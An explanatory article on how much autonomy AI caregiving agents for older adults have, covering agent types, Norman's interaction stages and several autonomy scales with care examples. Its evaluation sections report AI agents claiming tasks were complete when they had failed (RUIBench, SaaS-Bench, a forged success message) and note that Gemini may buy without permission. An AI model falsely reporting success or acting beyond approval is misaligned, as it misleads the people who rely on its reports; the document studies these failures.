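# Levels of Autonomy for AI Caregiving Agents Supporting Older Adults

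## What caregiving agents do and who is involved

A caregiving agent is software, sometimes inside a robot, that carries out care-related tasks for an older person using tools, devices or services. It might explain a blood test, order groceries through a phone app, follow up on a dose of medicine that a dispenser did not record, or remind someone with dementia to drink water. Many of the newer agents rely on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret ordinary speech and writing and produce suitable replies or instructions. Much of the debate about these agents is over how much of a task the software should do alone and when a person should decide.

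Interest in caregiving agents comes largely from a shortage of caregivers. China had 323.38 million people aged 60 and over at the end of 2025, or 23% of its population, according to official statistics in China Daily's *Large AI models, terminals transform eldercare* (2026). In the United Kingdom, about 982,000 people were living with dementia in 2024, at a cost of about £42 billion a year, roughly half of it for unpaid care (Medda and Gong, 2026, *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*). *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) cites projections that the number of people in the United States who need help with daily activities will triple by 2050, while the number of relatives per older adult will fall from seven in 2010 to three in 2050.

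### What makes software an agent

When a home medicine dispenser has no record of a scheduled dose, an agent responds differently from older software.

A reminder app can sound an alarm, and a connected dispenser can notify a relative. The relative then has to find out what happened. The older adult may have taken the tablet from another packet, the message may be late, or the dispenser may be broken. If the relative describes the alert to a chatbot that only answers questions, it can list these explanations and suggest whom to call. It does not make the call or track whether anyone resolved the problem after the conversation ends.

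An agent takes on the steps in between. In Medda and Gong's example, the software looks up the care plan, earlier messages, and any known absence or device fault. It then proposes a response, which might be a reminder, a repair request or nothing at all, and checks that the care plan and the person's current consent allow it. If they allow a reminder, it sends one and waits for an acknowledgement. If none comes, it follows a fallback set in advance by the care service and keeps the task open until a person accepts responsibility for it or a documented reason to stop applies. An agent in this sense plans, keeps records from one step to the next, uses tools, and acts on the results. The agent in this example cannot change the medicine because it was designed without a tool for doing so. Even if every step goes well, the care service may not know whether the person swallowed the tablet.

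A good deal depends on the record-keeping in that definition. Medda and Gong ran a software test on 18 scripted care situations, with mock services and no patients. Their full design reached the required result in all 18. A simple rule-based program that turned each event directly into an action reached it in two, and a stand-in for a one-off chatbot, with no lasting memory or permission checks, in one. When they removed only the full design's record of unfinished work, it lost all six tasks it should have kept open. They derived the situations from the same requirements that shaped the design, so the perfect score is weak evidence about real care, and the effect of removing one component is more informative.

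Giving an agent a task also means giving it some discretion. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegation, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and points out that agents have to interpret vague instructions. Older people's requests can be very vague. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 smartphone requests from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84, and about a fifth were indirect. One was "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it," which could refer to a video, a phone call or the ringtone. An agent has to ask or guess which, as a grandchild holding the phone would.

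### Four kinds of caregiving agent

**Health information assistants** find and explain medical information. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a health service within its chatbot ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* lists explaining test results and preparing for appointments among its uses. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data. ChatGPT can then compare a new result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment, and send updates unprompted, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. These assistants are the least agent-like of the four types because they still mostly answer questions. The user decides whether to see a doctor, and a clinician diagnoses and prescribes. OpenAI does not intend the service for diagnosis or treatment, and directs anyone with urgent symptoms to professional help.

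More than 300 million people of all ages ask ChatGPT about health each week, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Trials with older adults are much smaller. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes an early-stage deployment in which researchers are placing an LLM voice assistant called Robin in the apartments of people who live independently within an assisted living community.

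**Phone-operating agents** tap, swipe and type on a phone's screen much as a person would, so someone who finds apps confusing does not need to learn each one. Google's Gemini assistant began doing this in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. Siddiqui (2026) found in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that the list of permitted apps had grown to 114 by 12 November, and that Google had announced an expansion to the UK, India and Japan that week. Some of the listed apps do not work with Gemini yet. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a meal through Zomato, an Indian delivery app, it found the restaurant and the dish, picked the portion size, filled the cart, and stopped so that Siddiqui could pay.

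Google designed that stop deliberately. *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that Gemini may hand control back for passwords, payment details and final transactions, and that it aims to ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address. Google also warns that Gemini may press the wrong button, buy something without permission, or report an unfinished task as done. It tells users to watch the agent closely, to avoid using it in emergencies, and to accept responsibility for what it does. These requirements are demanding for someone who wanted the agent because they find phone screens hard to follow.

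Older people do use such services when the offer is good enough. Alibaba's Qwen app can place food and drink orders, among other errands. Over six days in February 2026, about 1.56 million people aged 60 and over made their first-ever online purchase through it, according to company figures in Wang (2026), *Qwen App's CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders*. These older newcomers were able to complete a purchase through the app, but Alibaba was running a promotion worth 3 billion yuan (about $431 million) at the time, and the figures don't show how many continued without the discounts.

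**Care coordination and monitoring agents** pass requests and warnings between an older person and the people who provide care. In a US study of 88 people whose outpatient care was split among providers, 57% reported at least one coordination problem, and 18% reported harm or waste that they attributed to poor coordination, such as a drug interaction or a repeated test (Kern and colleagues, cited by Medda and Gong). In the Chinese city of Tianjin, the technology company Baidu and the care operator Zhongmin Jukang run a coordination and monitoring service. A resident speaks to a desktop device, an LLM interprets the request, and several agents turn it into an order for a canteen, a shop or an online doctor. Radar sensors and smart mattresses detect possible falls and alert the resident, the family and local emergency responders.

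The software handles sorting and dispatching, while people still cook meals, see patients and respond in person to falls. China Daily reported that about 30% of the 22,000 older residents around one Tianjin road have the device. The operator's chairman said that each caregiver now supports 120 to 150 people, up from a previous limit of 20 to 30. This figure comes from the company running the service and measures workload, so it doesn't show how well caregivers serve their clients or how much they see them.

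**Home robots** are caregiving agents with a physical presence in the home. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brian and Brenda Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, who have a wheeled Stretch robot from a University of New Hampshire laboratory. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks Brian, who has dementia and a brain injury, whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it plays a workout video. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, still looks after him. She sought a robot because the couple could not recruit enough home care. Both are 59, younger than most people these agents support, and theirs is one household in a pilot. In May 2026 humanoid robots were still far from useful in most homes, and one that fell could injure a person with limited mobility.

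Some products, such as the tabletop companion device ElliQ, do not fit neatly into any of these descriptions. ElliQ gives medication reminders, searches the internet and can start a phone call to someone on the user's contact list, according to the US National Council on Aging's *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*.

The number of older people who use agents is harder to establish than the number of products. In February 2025, 55% of Americans aged 50 and over had at some time used an AI system that they spoke or typed to, and 14% had used AI for health information, according to the University of Michigan's *Older adults and AI*. In the same survey, the National Poll on Healthy Aging, 46% had very little or no trust in AI-generated information. The survey predates nearly all the services described above, and use has probably grown since, though it has not reached everyone. In November 2026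 the reporter Han (2026), in *AI가 뭔데 이렇게 난리예요?* ("What is AI, that there's such a fuss?"), met a man in his seventies near a Seoul park who had not heard of assistants that book restaurants and make phone calls.

### The older person, the family caregiver and the professional

Three parties have a stake in most care tasks. The older person receives the care and often gives the agent its instructions. The family caregiver is usually an unpaid relative, such as a spouse or child. Spruill (2026) reports in *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* that about one in four American adults cares for a loved one. Fetterolf and colleagues put the value of family care at $600 billion a year. The professional may be a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, but is often a low-paid home aide. Home health and personal care aides held about 3.7 million US jobs in 2022, and their median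 pay in 2023 was $33,530.

Any of the three may be the agent's user. Google's examples of requests to Gemini include ordering groceries to "my mom's house", where the daughter or son gives the instruction and the mother gets whatever is ordered. The roles can also overlap. Brenda Marquis, for example, is disabled and cares for her husband.

Different parties can want very different things from the same device. Fetterolf and colleagues illustrate this with Isaiah, an 80-year-old widower with dementia who lives alone. His son, who lives two hundred miles away, has installed an Alexa voice assistant and pays a care worker to visit three times a week. Isaiah uses Alexa to play music. His son uses its phone app to see how often his father talks to it, and takes frequent use as a sign that all is well. Isaiah does not understand that his son is monitoring him. The care worker suspects that her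 employer can listen to her at work. Unlike the son, she has no access to the recordings.

The son is worried and far away, and the worker would like to do her job unobserved. Neither is behaving badly, but the speaker Isaiah agreed to for music also works as a monitor. Replacing it with an agent would raise the stakes, because an agent could act on what it collects, perhaps by ringing the son after a quiet morning or reporting that the worker arrived late. Somebody would have to decide whose instructions it follows. Under Medda and Gong's design, a relative does not gain authority simply by being available, which would at least stop the son from becoming the decision-maker by default.

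### Two meanings of autonomy

Writers on caregiving agents use "autonomy" to mean two things. Agent autonomy is how much of a task the agent does without a person's input. Personal autonomy is the older person's ability to direct their own life, including by choosing to delegate. In the position paper *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, An (2025) discusses both and argues that there is too little research on how to align them.

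Giving an agent more autonomy does not always leave the older person with less. Mary, in another of Fetterolf and colleagues' illustrative cases, is 86, housebound and mentally sharp, and her daughter does her shopping. Suppose Mary had an agent that filled an online cart from her spoken list and left the final order to her. The agent would do nearly all the work, and Mary would have more say over her groceries than she has now. If the agent instead repeated last week's order without asking, it would gain further autonomy at the expense of Mary's. Restricting the agent would not necessarily help her either. If it asked for permission at every tap, and Mary found the screen hard to read, she might give up and go back to waiting for her daughter.

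Personal autonomy can also change while the agent does the same work. In earlier research that An reviews, some older adults liked unprompted exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off. An off switch lets them refuse the reminders, even though the agent still sends them unprompted when they are on.

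## Dividing a care task into interaction stages

An agent can do nearly all of one part of a task and none of another. In Siddiqui's test, Gemini filled the cart without help and left the payment to Siddiqui, so a single label such as "highly autonomous" would fit the shopping but not the paying. Researchers therefore divide a task into interaction stages, such as setting the goal, planning, acting and checking the result, and ask who does each one. The division that An starts from is forty years old and describes a person operating a machine without an agent.

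### Norman's seven stages and two gulfs

In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) described two gaps between people and machines. The gulf of execution is the gap between a person's goals and the actions a machine accepts. For example, someone running a bath cares about the temperature of the water and how fast the tub fills, but the taps control hot water and cold water. To make the bath hotter without filling it faster, the person has to turn both taps at once. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine shows and what the person needs to know to tell whether they have achieved their goal. Norman's own refrigerator had both problems. Its two dials affected each other in ways the labels did not explain, and the temperature took 24 hours to settle, by which time an owner might have forgotten the original setting.

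Norman divided the crossing of these gulfs into seven stages. Suppose that Joan, an invented woman of 78, uses a phone app to book her own ride to a clinic:

1. Goal: Joan wants to be at the clinic for her 10:30 appointment on Thursday.
2. Intention: she decides to book a car rather than ask a neighbour.
3. Plan: she works out what the app needs, which is an address, a pick-up time and a card number.
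4. Execution: she types and taps.
5. Perception: she sees a new screen with a map, a time and a price.
6. Interpretation: she takes this to mean that a car will come at 9:50.
7. Evaluation: she compares that with what she wanted, including whether the car is going to the right place.

The intention, plan and execution stages cross the gulf of execution, and the perception, interpretation and evaluation stages cross the gulf of evaluation. The goal belongs to both because Joan starts from it and later compares the result with it.

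A phone agent that understands speech would spare Joan the typing and tapping, but she would have to predict how it would interpret her words. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, calls this difficulty "envisioning". In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), a study of office software rather than care, three participants had trouble turning their goals into concrete instructions. They usually began with broad requests that left key decisions to the agent, and did not state assumptions or limits for it to follow.

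### Which stages an agent takes over

*Designing for Human-Agent Interaction* (Lewis, 1998) used Norman's stages to sort research on software agents by what the software automated. An summarises three types of agent from that work. Each type takes over some stages from the person, who then loses a chance to notice mistakes in those stages.

A semi-autonomous agent leaves the goal and intention to the person and does everything else. An's example is a price-comparison tool that searches several databases after the user enters some preferences. The user can judge the offers on the screen, but cannot tell whether a better one is missing because a database was down or because the tool misapplied a preference. Lewis held that people need a detailed mental model of such a system and an interface for monitoring it.

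A filter agent takes over perception, interpretation and evaluation, as an email filter does when it picks out important messages. The person still sets goals, makes plans and acts, but sees only the events the agent selects. In care, this could be a monitoring service that passes only some sensor readings on to an older adult's daughter. She can question only the readings she receives, and when none arrive, she cannot tell whether nothing happened or the filter withheld something.

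An adaptive agent learns from what the person has done before, predicts what they will want next, and takes over intention, planning and execution. A grocery agent that reorders the same food every Friday is one example. The person sees and judges the result only after the agent has acted. Because they never formed an intention about that order, they have no request to compare it with and may not notice a problem until they unpack the bag.

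Lewis found that most agent research of the time automated a single stage, and expected progress to come from methods that handled several at once. Today's phone agents do that, and can combine all three types in one errand. If Joan asks for a ride, the agent plans and books it, may guess the destination from earlier trips, and then gives her a short summary instead of the confirmation screen. She no longer sees the search, the guess or whatever the summary left out.

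### Stages for finding health information

An argues that designers should work out the stages separately for each kind of care task, and sketches five possible stages for health information, each with a range of agent autonomy.

| Stage | Low agent autonomy | High agent autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the need | Waits for the older person's request | Recommends information the person might want |
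| Select sources | Searches the sources the person chose | Chooses sources from the person's past searches |
| Form the question | Takes the person's question as given | Writes search queries from the person's description |
| Browse and digest | Shows the top results | Combines the results and highlights what may interest the person |
| Update the need | Waits for a new request | Suggests a different direction for the search |

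Browsing also has a middle position, at which the agent combines the results when asked but highlights nothing.

This layout is useful because the settings can differ from row to row. Someone with a new diagnosis of diabetes might be glad to have the agent write the search queries, yet want it to search only the websites her clinic recommended. An calls the table "a potential framework" and had not tested it. The table does not show which settings older people prefer or which lead them to better information, and An wants to develop measures of their perceived autonomy before settling on a level.

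Chatbots make the rows hard to separate, because one reply can cover several of them. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, asked 15 adults to think aloud while they used a chatbot to look into imagined health problems. They point out that a single combined answer spares people the work of choosing among sources. People still have to judge whether the answer is accurate, complete and applicable to them, which is harder if the chatbot doesn't show the sources it chose. An agent at the high end of An's second row therefore needs to show its choice, or the user may not realise that it made one.

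An's table also ends before any action is taken. By the last row, Joan might know she needs an eye examination, but no stage covers making the appointment, paying for it or finding out whether the clinic accepted the booking. An assistant that only explains things doesn't need those stages, but an agent that books or pays needs further stages for choosing an action, getting approval, carrying it out and checking what happened.

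### The four stages used for robots

Robotics research often uses a shorter division that does include action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four kinds of function that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can then use numbered scales to rate how far a machine takes over each one.

It is useful in care to distinguish analysis from decisions. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) explain in *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human-computer interaction, that analysis only draws inferences, while a decision also rests on assumptions about costs and values. For example, a home robot that infers a man has drunk nothing since breakfast is doing analysis, and he could check the inference by looking at his cup. If the robot then wakes him from a nap to offer water, its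 decision assumes that drinking matters more than sleeping. He may disagree with that assumption even though the inference is correct.

*Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021) used the four stages to design two ways of driving a telepresence robot, a screen and camera on wheels through which a distant caregiver can visit an older person. In the less automated mode, the caregiver and the robot both watched for obstacles. The caregiver alone analysed the situation and chose the route, and the robot helped with the driving by slowing down near objects. In the more automated mode, the caregiver picked a destination on a map, and the robot planned the path and drove there. Twenty participants played the caregiver in a laboratory built like a home. They performed better with more automation on simple tasks and with less on complex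 ones. A humanoid robot stood in for the older resident, so the results apply to the caregiver's driving rather than to the quality of care.

These four stages only partly match Norman's. Acquiring and analysing information are close to perception and interpretation, deciding covers intention and plan, and acting is execution. The goal has no stage of its own, so in Olatunji and colleagues' more automated mode, the caregiver's choice of destination and the robot's choice of path both fall under "decide". There is also no stage for comparing the result with the goal. This hardly matters for a robot in a hallway, since the caregiver can see on the camera whether it has reached the kitchen, but it matters more for an errand whose result comes days later.

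### A ride to the clinic

Suppose Joan now gives her errand to a phone agent. "Get me a car to the clinic for my appointment on Thursday," she says, "and pay for it." Her calendar has the entry "clinic, 10:30" with no address. The appointment is at an eye clinic across town, where she has never been. Her last six rides were to her family doctor's clinic on Mill Road.

Joan's goal is to be at the eye clinic by 10:30, but the agent wrongly takes "the clinic" to mean Mill Road. It carries out every later stage correctly. It forms the intention of booking a car, plans a 9:50 pick-up and payment with her saved card, and executes the booking. It perceives a confirmation screen and interprets it as showing a successful payment and a ride that will arrive at 10:15. It then evaluates the result against its mistaken goal and finds a match, because the car will reach Mill Road before 10:30. It tells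 Joan, "Your car to the clinic will come at 9:50 on Thursday. The fare was $18." Nothing in that message would make her suspicious, so she discovers the mistake only at the Mill Road reception desk.

If Joan had booked the car herself, she would have had a fair chance of catching a wrong address at the evaluation stage, because she would have compared the screen with the appointment she had in mind. The agent compares the screen with its own version of her request, which already contains the mistake, so checking again would not reveal it.

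Agents can fail at evaluation even when they have the goal right. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents operate robots, Anthropic's Claude Code claimed to have completed the task at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex did so at the end of 70.9%. The rates were lower in *CodeActionBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, where three other systems wrongly claimed success on 15% to 34% of their failures.

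Often the agent already had evidence of the failure. For 23 of the tasks, *RUIBench* gave a fresh AI judge only the final images that the agent had received, and the judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. A separate checker therefore looks worthwhile, but its value depends on what it can see. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports a small software experiment in which a separate judge accepted false progress at a rate of 0.44 when the measure of success was hidden from it. The rate fell to zero when the judge could compare the work with a list of requirements. When the agent judged its own work, the rate was 0.50 even though it could see the requirements.

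Joan's true destination is hidden, as the measure was. A separate checker given "Mill Road" as the goal would correctly approve the booking based on the information it had. None of these tests involved older users or counted how often agents misread a request, so it is unclear how common her problem would be.

The best time to catch the misreading is before the agent pays. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of agent design principles, recommends that an agent show its provisional interpretation of a request so that the user can correct it. It also recommends that the agent compare the result with the request when it reports back. In its flight-booking example, the agent gives the fare and adds that the plane lands 30 minutes after the user's deadline. Joan's agent could have asked, "Is Thursday's appointment at Mill Road, where your last six rides went?" This would have shown her both the guess and the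 reason for it. If she was unsure of the address, she could have confirmed it from the appointment letter, which does not depend on the agent's assumptions.

Joan wants the booking so that she can reach the clinic and have her eyes examined, so a confirmed booking, even with the right address, is not yet the outcome she wants. Norman called this the problem of level. A person who wants to improve the look of a letter may first decide to change the paragraphs, then to edit the formatting codes, and each of these intentions needs its own check. Checking single actions doesn't establish whether the larger task succeeded. In *RUIBench*, telling agents which of their actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

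A message from another company's system can be an equally unreliable sign that a task is done. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site. The researchers showed it a forged success message, and it declared the job finished without checking the order status. Closure means confirmation that a task reached its intended outcome. For Joan's ride, a message from the ride company would not be enough, and the agent would need some sign that she had arrived at the eye clinic, such as a check-in there or her own word.

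### A task that nobody requested

Joan asked for something, but a monitoring agent may begin a task without a request, which seems to leave Norman's sequence without its first stage, setting a goal. For example, when the medicine dispenser has no record of a morning dose, nobody has set a goal that morning, and the task begins when the agent perceives the gap in the record.

Norman illustrated this difficulty with an operator who monitors a complex process and responds when an indicator drifts out of range or an alarm goes off. The operator has to diagnose the problem and then set a goal based on the diagnosis. Evaluation therefore includes checking whether the diagnosis was right, as well as whether the action worked.

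The dispenser agent goes through the stages in the same order. It perceives the missing record, interprets it as a missed dose and compares that with the care plan. It then forms the goal of getting the person to take the tablet and sends a reminder. If she had already taken a tablet from another packet, the reminder might lead her to take a second one. An agent that checked only its own action could still conclude that everything had worked, because the reminder arrived on time and she acknowledged it.

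The stages still apply, but they start partway through the cycle because the goal comes from a care plan that somebody wrote earlier, perhaps months ago. The older person may not have had a say in that plan. An agent that treats it as a current request could keep pursuing something the person no longer wants.

Designers call an arrangement in which either the person or the computer may start something mixed-initiative interaction. In *Dialogue* (2025), another chapter of their textbook, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta explain that such a system can estimate what the user wants, calculate the expected value of acting, and act only when that value is high enough. For the dispenser, let *p* be the probability that the person missed the dose, *b* the benefit of reminding her if she did, and *c* the cost of reminding her if she did not. In the simplest version, a reminder is worth sending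 when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If a needless reminder is only a nuisance (cost *c* = 1, benefit *b* = 10), the agent should send one whenever the probability of a missed dose is above about 9%. If a needless reminder could lead to a dangerous double dose (*c* = 30), the probability has to be above 75%. These numbers are invented to show how much the threshold depends on *b* and *c*. Software can estimate the probability from records, but a person has to supply *b* and *c* because they are judgements about someone's health and peace of mind. The agent can also ask, "Have you had your tablet this morning?" Asking is often better when a wrong guess could do harm, though each question takes some of the person's time and attention.

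### Whether the stages are real

Norman found the seven-stage division useful for practical work, but he did not think that people's minds work in seven steps. He warned that people skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. In a footnote in *Cognitive Engineering*, he says that he had earlier counted four stages and does not believe there are "clean, separable stages."

*Dialogue* recounts a later objection by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh that Norman's model assumes users already know the available options, whereas people often discover what they can do by trying things. According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a classification of the ways AI systems handle what users mean, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people draw on plans and depart from them as circumstances change. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, raise similar doubts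 about the four-stage division. They agree with a colleague that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

Intention and plan are even harder for an analyst to identify in a language model. Some older dialogue systems matched a request against a library of plans, so a programmer could look up which plan the system had recognised. As *How Systems Treat Intent* observes, current systems often have no such library. The model produces text and actions in a loop, and its processing may not have separate parts for the intention and the plan.

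Some software gives the loop a structure like Norman's. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, describes programs that have the model record an evaluation, a memory and a next goal as it works. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 noted at step 124 of 210 that a bill had the wrong date, and set a goal of correcting it. It later claimed success, although the finished work failed the benchmark's check. An "evaluation" entry shows that the model wrote an assessment at that point, but not that the assessment was correct or that the model used it later.

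The stages are therefore best treated as a convenient way to analyze a task, whether a person or a language model performs it. Some boundaries between stages coincide with events outside the model. For example, a payment leaves Joan's account at a definite moment, and the software around the model can block it until she approves, however the model decided to make it. No such event marks when the agent took "the clinic" to mean Mill Road, so a designer has to create one, for instance by requiring the agent to write down the destination and show it to Joan before it can open the ride app.

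## Levels of autonomy and what they measure

If Joan's agent has to show her the destination before it opens the ride app, it has less autonomy at that stage than an agent that books the ride straight away. Scales of autonomy give such differences a number or a name. Some rate how much say a person has in a computer's decisions, some describe which parts of the work a machine does, and some sort systems by who may hand a task to whom. Because the scales measure different things, an agent can rank high on one and low on another for the same behaviour.

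### Ten levels for a computer's decisions

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control submerged vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated them, roughly as follows:

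1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
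10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the computer needs approval before it acts. From level 7 up, the computer always acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told about it. Suppose an agent repeats Mary's grocery order every Friday. At level 7, she gets a message listing what it bought and may spot a mistake. At level 8, the agent places the same order, but she finds out what it bought only if she thinks to ask. The numbers only rank the levels, so level 8 is not twice as autonomous as level 4.

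Parasuraman and colleagues kept the idea of levels but let designers set a separate level for each of their four stages. A fall monitor might collect and analyse radar readings on its own, while a person decides whether to call an ambulance. It would be near the top of the scale for acquiring and analysing information and near the bottom for deciding.

Even a careful rating does not show which level a designer should choose. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, report that Sheridan later explained that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Sheridan gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

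### What a robot senses, plans and does

Beer, Fisk and Rogers developed a scale of robot autonomy in 2014. They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan, and act towards a particular goal without outside control. The scale has ten levels, from manual control to full autonomy, and each level specifies whether the person, the robot or both sense, plan and act. In assisted teleoperation, for example, a person drives the robot and the robot intervenes to avoid an obstacle. In executive control, near the top of the scale, the person gives only a broad goal such as "go to the kitchen".

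An agent's rating on such a scale depends on whether the scale counts setting the goal as part of the work. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, reviewed 70 studies and recorded who handled each of a robot's functions, including its vision, hearing, movement and speech. They classed a robot as fully autonomous if it chose all its own actions, even if a person had set its goal. One robot in that class fetched food and cleaned on request. Joan's ride agent would also be fully autonomous by this rule, although she set the goal.

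Maure and Bruno's rule for shared functions has the opposite effect. If a robot relied partly on a human operator to see, they recorded its vision as human. Another reviewer could reasonably have recorded it as shared. Maure and Bruno note that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy, and they cite an earlier review which found that researchers rarely explain why they gave a robot a particular level.

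### Who can take a task back

Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, examined 55 systems in which a person and an AI work the same controls, among them games, cars, powered wheelchairs and surgical instruments. They sorted the AI's part in each into five roles:

- **Supportive:** the AI helps with some of the person's tasks while the person stays mainly in control.
- **Delegated:** the person can also hand some tasks over to the AI.
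- **Cooptable:** the AI has tasks of its own, and the person can take some of them over.
- **Reciprocal:** the person can both hand tasks over and take them back.
- **Complementary:** the AI has tasks that the person never performs.

These roles describe how tasks move between the person and the AI, so they are not ranked levels. In all 55 systems, only the person moved tasks. One cooptable car drove itself around a track, less skilfully than a person might, and the driver could "tighten the reins", like a rider on a horse, to take more control. That arrangement suits someone who notices trouble early and can act on it.

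Cimolino and Graham record the AI's role separately from supervision, which is who corrects whom. In all nine mobility aids they examined, the AI corrected the person. One wheelchair inferred what its user wanted and steered accordingly. They write that it gave the AI more authority than the user, yet they classed the AI's role as supportive, which they define as leaving the person mainly in control. A family that read only the word "supportive" would misunderstand how much authority the AI had over the chair.

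An lists the same five roles when discussing agents for older adults. Cimolino and Graham, however, studied only people and machines that act together in real time, and they excluded a maps app that merely suggests destinations. An agent that books a ride while Joan makes tea shares no controls with her, so the roles fit it only by analogy.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a five-level scale for current AI agents, centered on the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

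| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, and may suggest actions but does not take them unasked | Direct the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Pause it, comment and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
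| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject, and supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, decides and acts alone | Read a log and use an emergency off switch |

Agents at levels 3 and 4 ask the user different kinds of questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses the example of a research report, where a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants the report to contain, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Similarly, a meal-planning agent could ask an older man, "What would you like to eat this week?" at level 3, or "I've chosen fish pie for Thursday. Is that all right?" at level 4. He might find the second question easier to answer, but he wouldn't learn from it which meals the agent had rejected.

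Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, who in care may not be the older person. When a daughter tells an agent to send groceries to her mother's house, the daughter is the user. If she approves every item, the agent is at level 4 or lower, but the scale does not account for her mother's involvement. Cimolino and Graham likewise designed their categories for one person and one AI. Many care tasks involve an older person, a relative and a professional, so a stated level means little unless it is clear whose involvement it describes.

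### Autonomy and capability

An alarm that reminds someone to take a tablet at eight every morning has almost no capability, but it acts without asking anyone. A phone agent that can find a restaurant, choose a dish and fill a cart is far more capable, but it has less autonomy at the checkout if it must stop there for the user to pay. Google decided that Gemini should stop before payment, and a more accurate model would still stop there unless Google changed that decision.

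Feng and colleagues argue for this separation. They treat autonomy as something developers decide. To illustrate, they describe how one agent, with its model and tools unchanged, would handle the same request at each of the five levels. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it could run all day without supervision. In care, removing a tool can be a firmer safeguard than lowering the agent's autonomy level. The medication agent that Medda and Gong describe has no tool for changing a prescription, so it could not change one even if someone mistakenly approved it.

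*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy differently, as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. By that definition, an agent that must ask permission at every step is still highly autonomous if it could manage without asking. Feng and colleagues would put the same agent near the bottom of their scale. "High autonomy" may therefore mean different things in two product descriptions.

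The test that Feng and colleagues propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also makes an agent's level depend on its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without any help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation and so on until it succeeds, and assigns a level based on the help it needed. An error-prone agent designed never to ask anyone anything would fail the unaided round and might receive a lower level, although by the paper's definition it belongs at level 5. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but an agent in someone's home may act without that help.

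For the same reason, a model's capability alone does not determine how much autonomy an agent should have. Joan's agent could use every ride app perfectly and still fail to identify the clinic she meant, because the address is in a letter on her kitchen table.

### Acting after a yes, and acting unless told no

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that gets no reply does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead with its proposed action at level 6.

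Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, describe two arrangements for home robots. A robot that acts only after the user agrees keeps the user informed and in control, but the user has to answer more questions. A robot that announces an action and proceeds unless the user objects requires less input, but the user may feel that it is taking decisions away from them.

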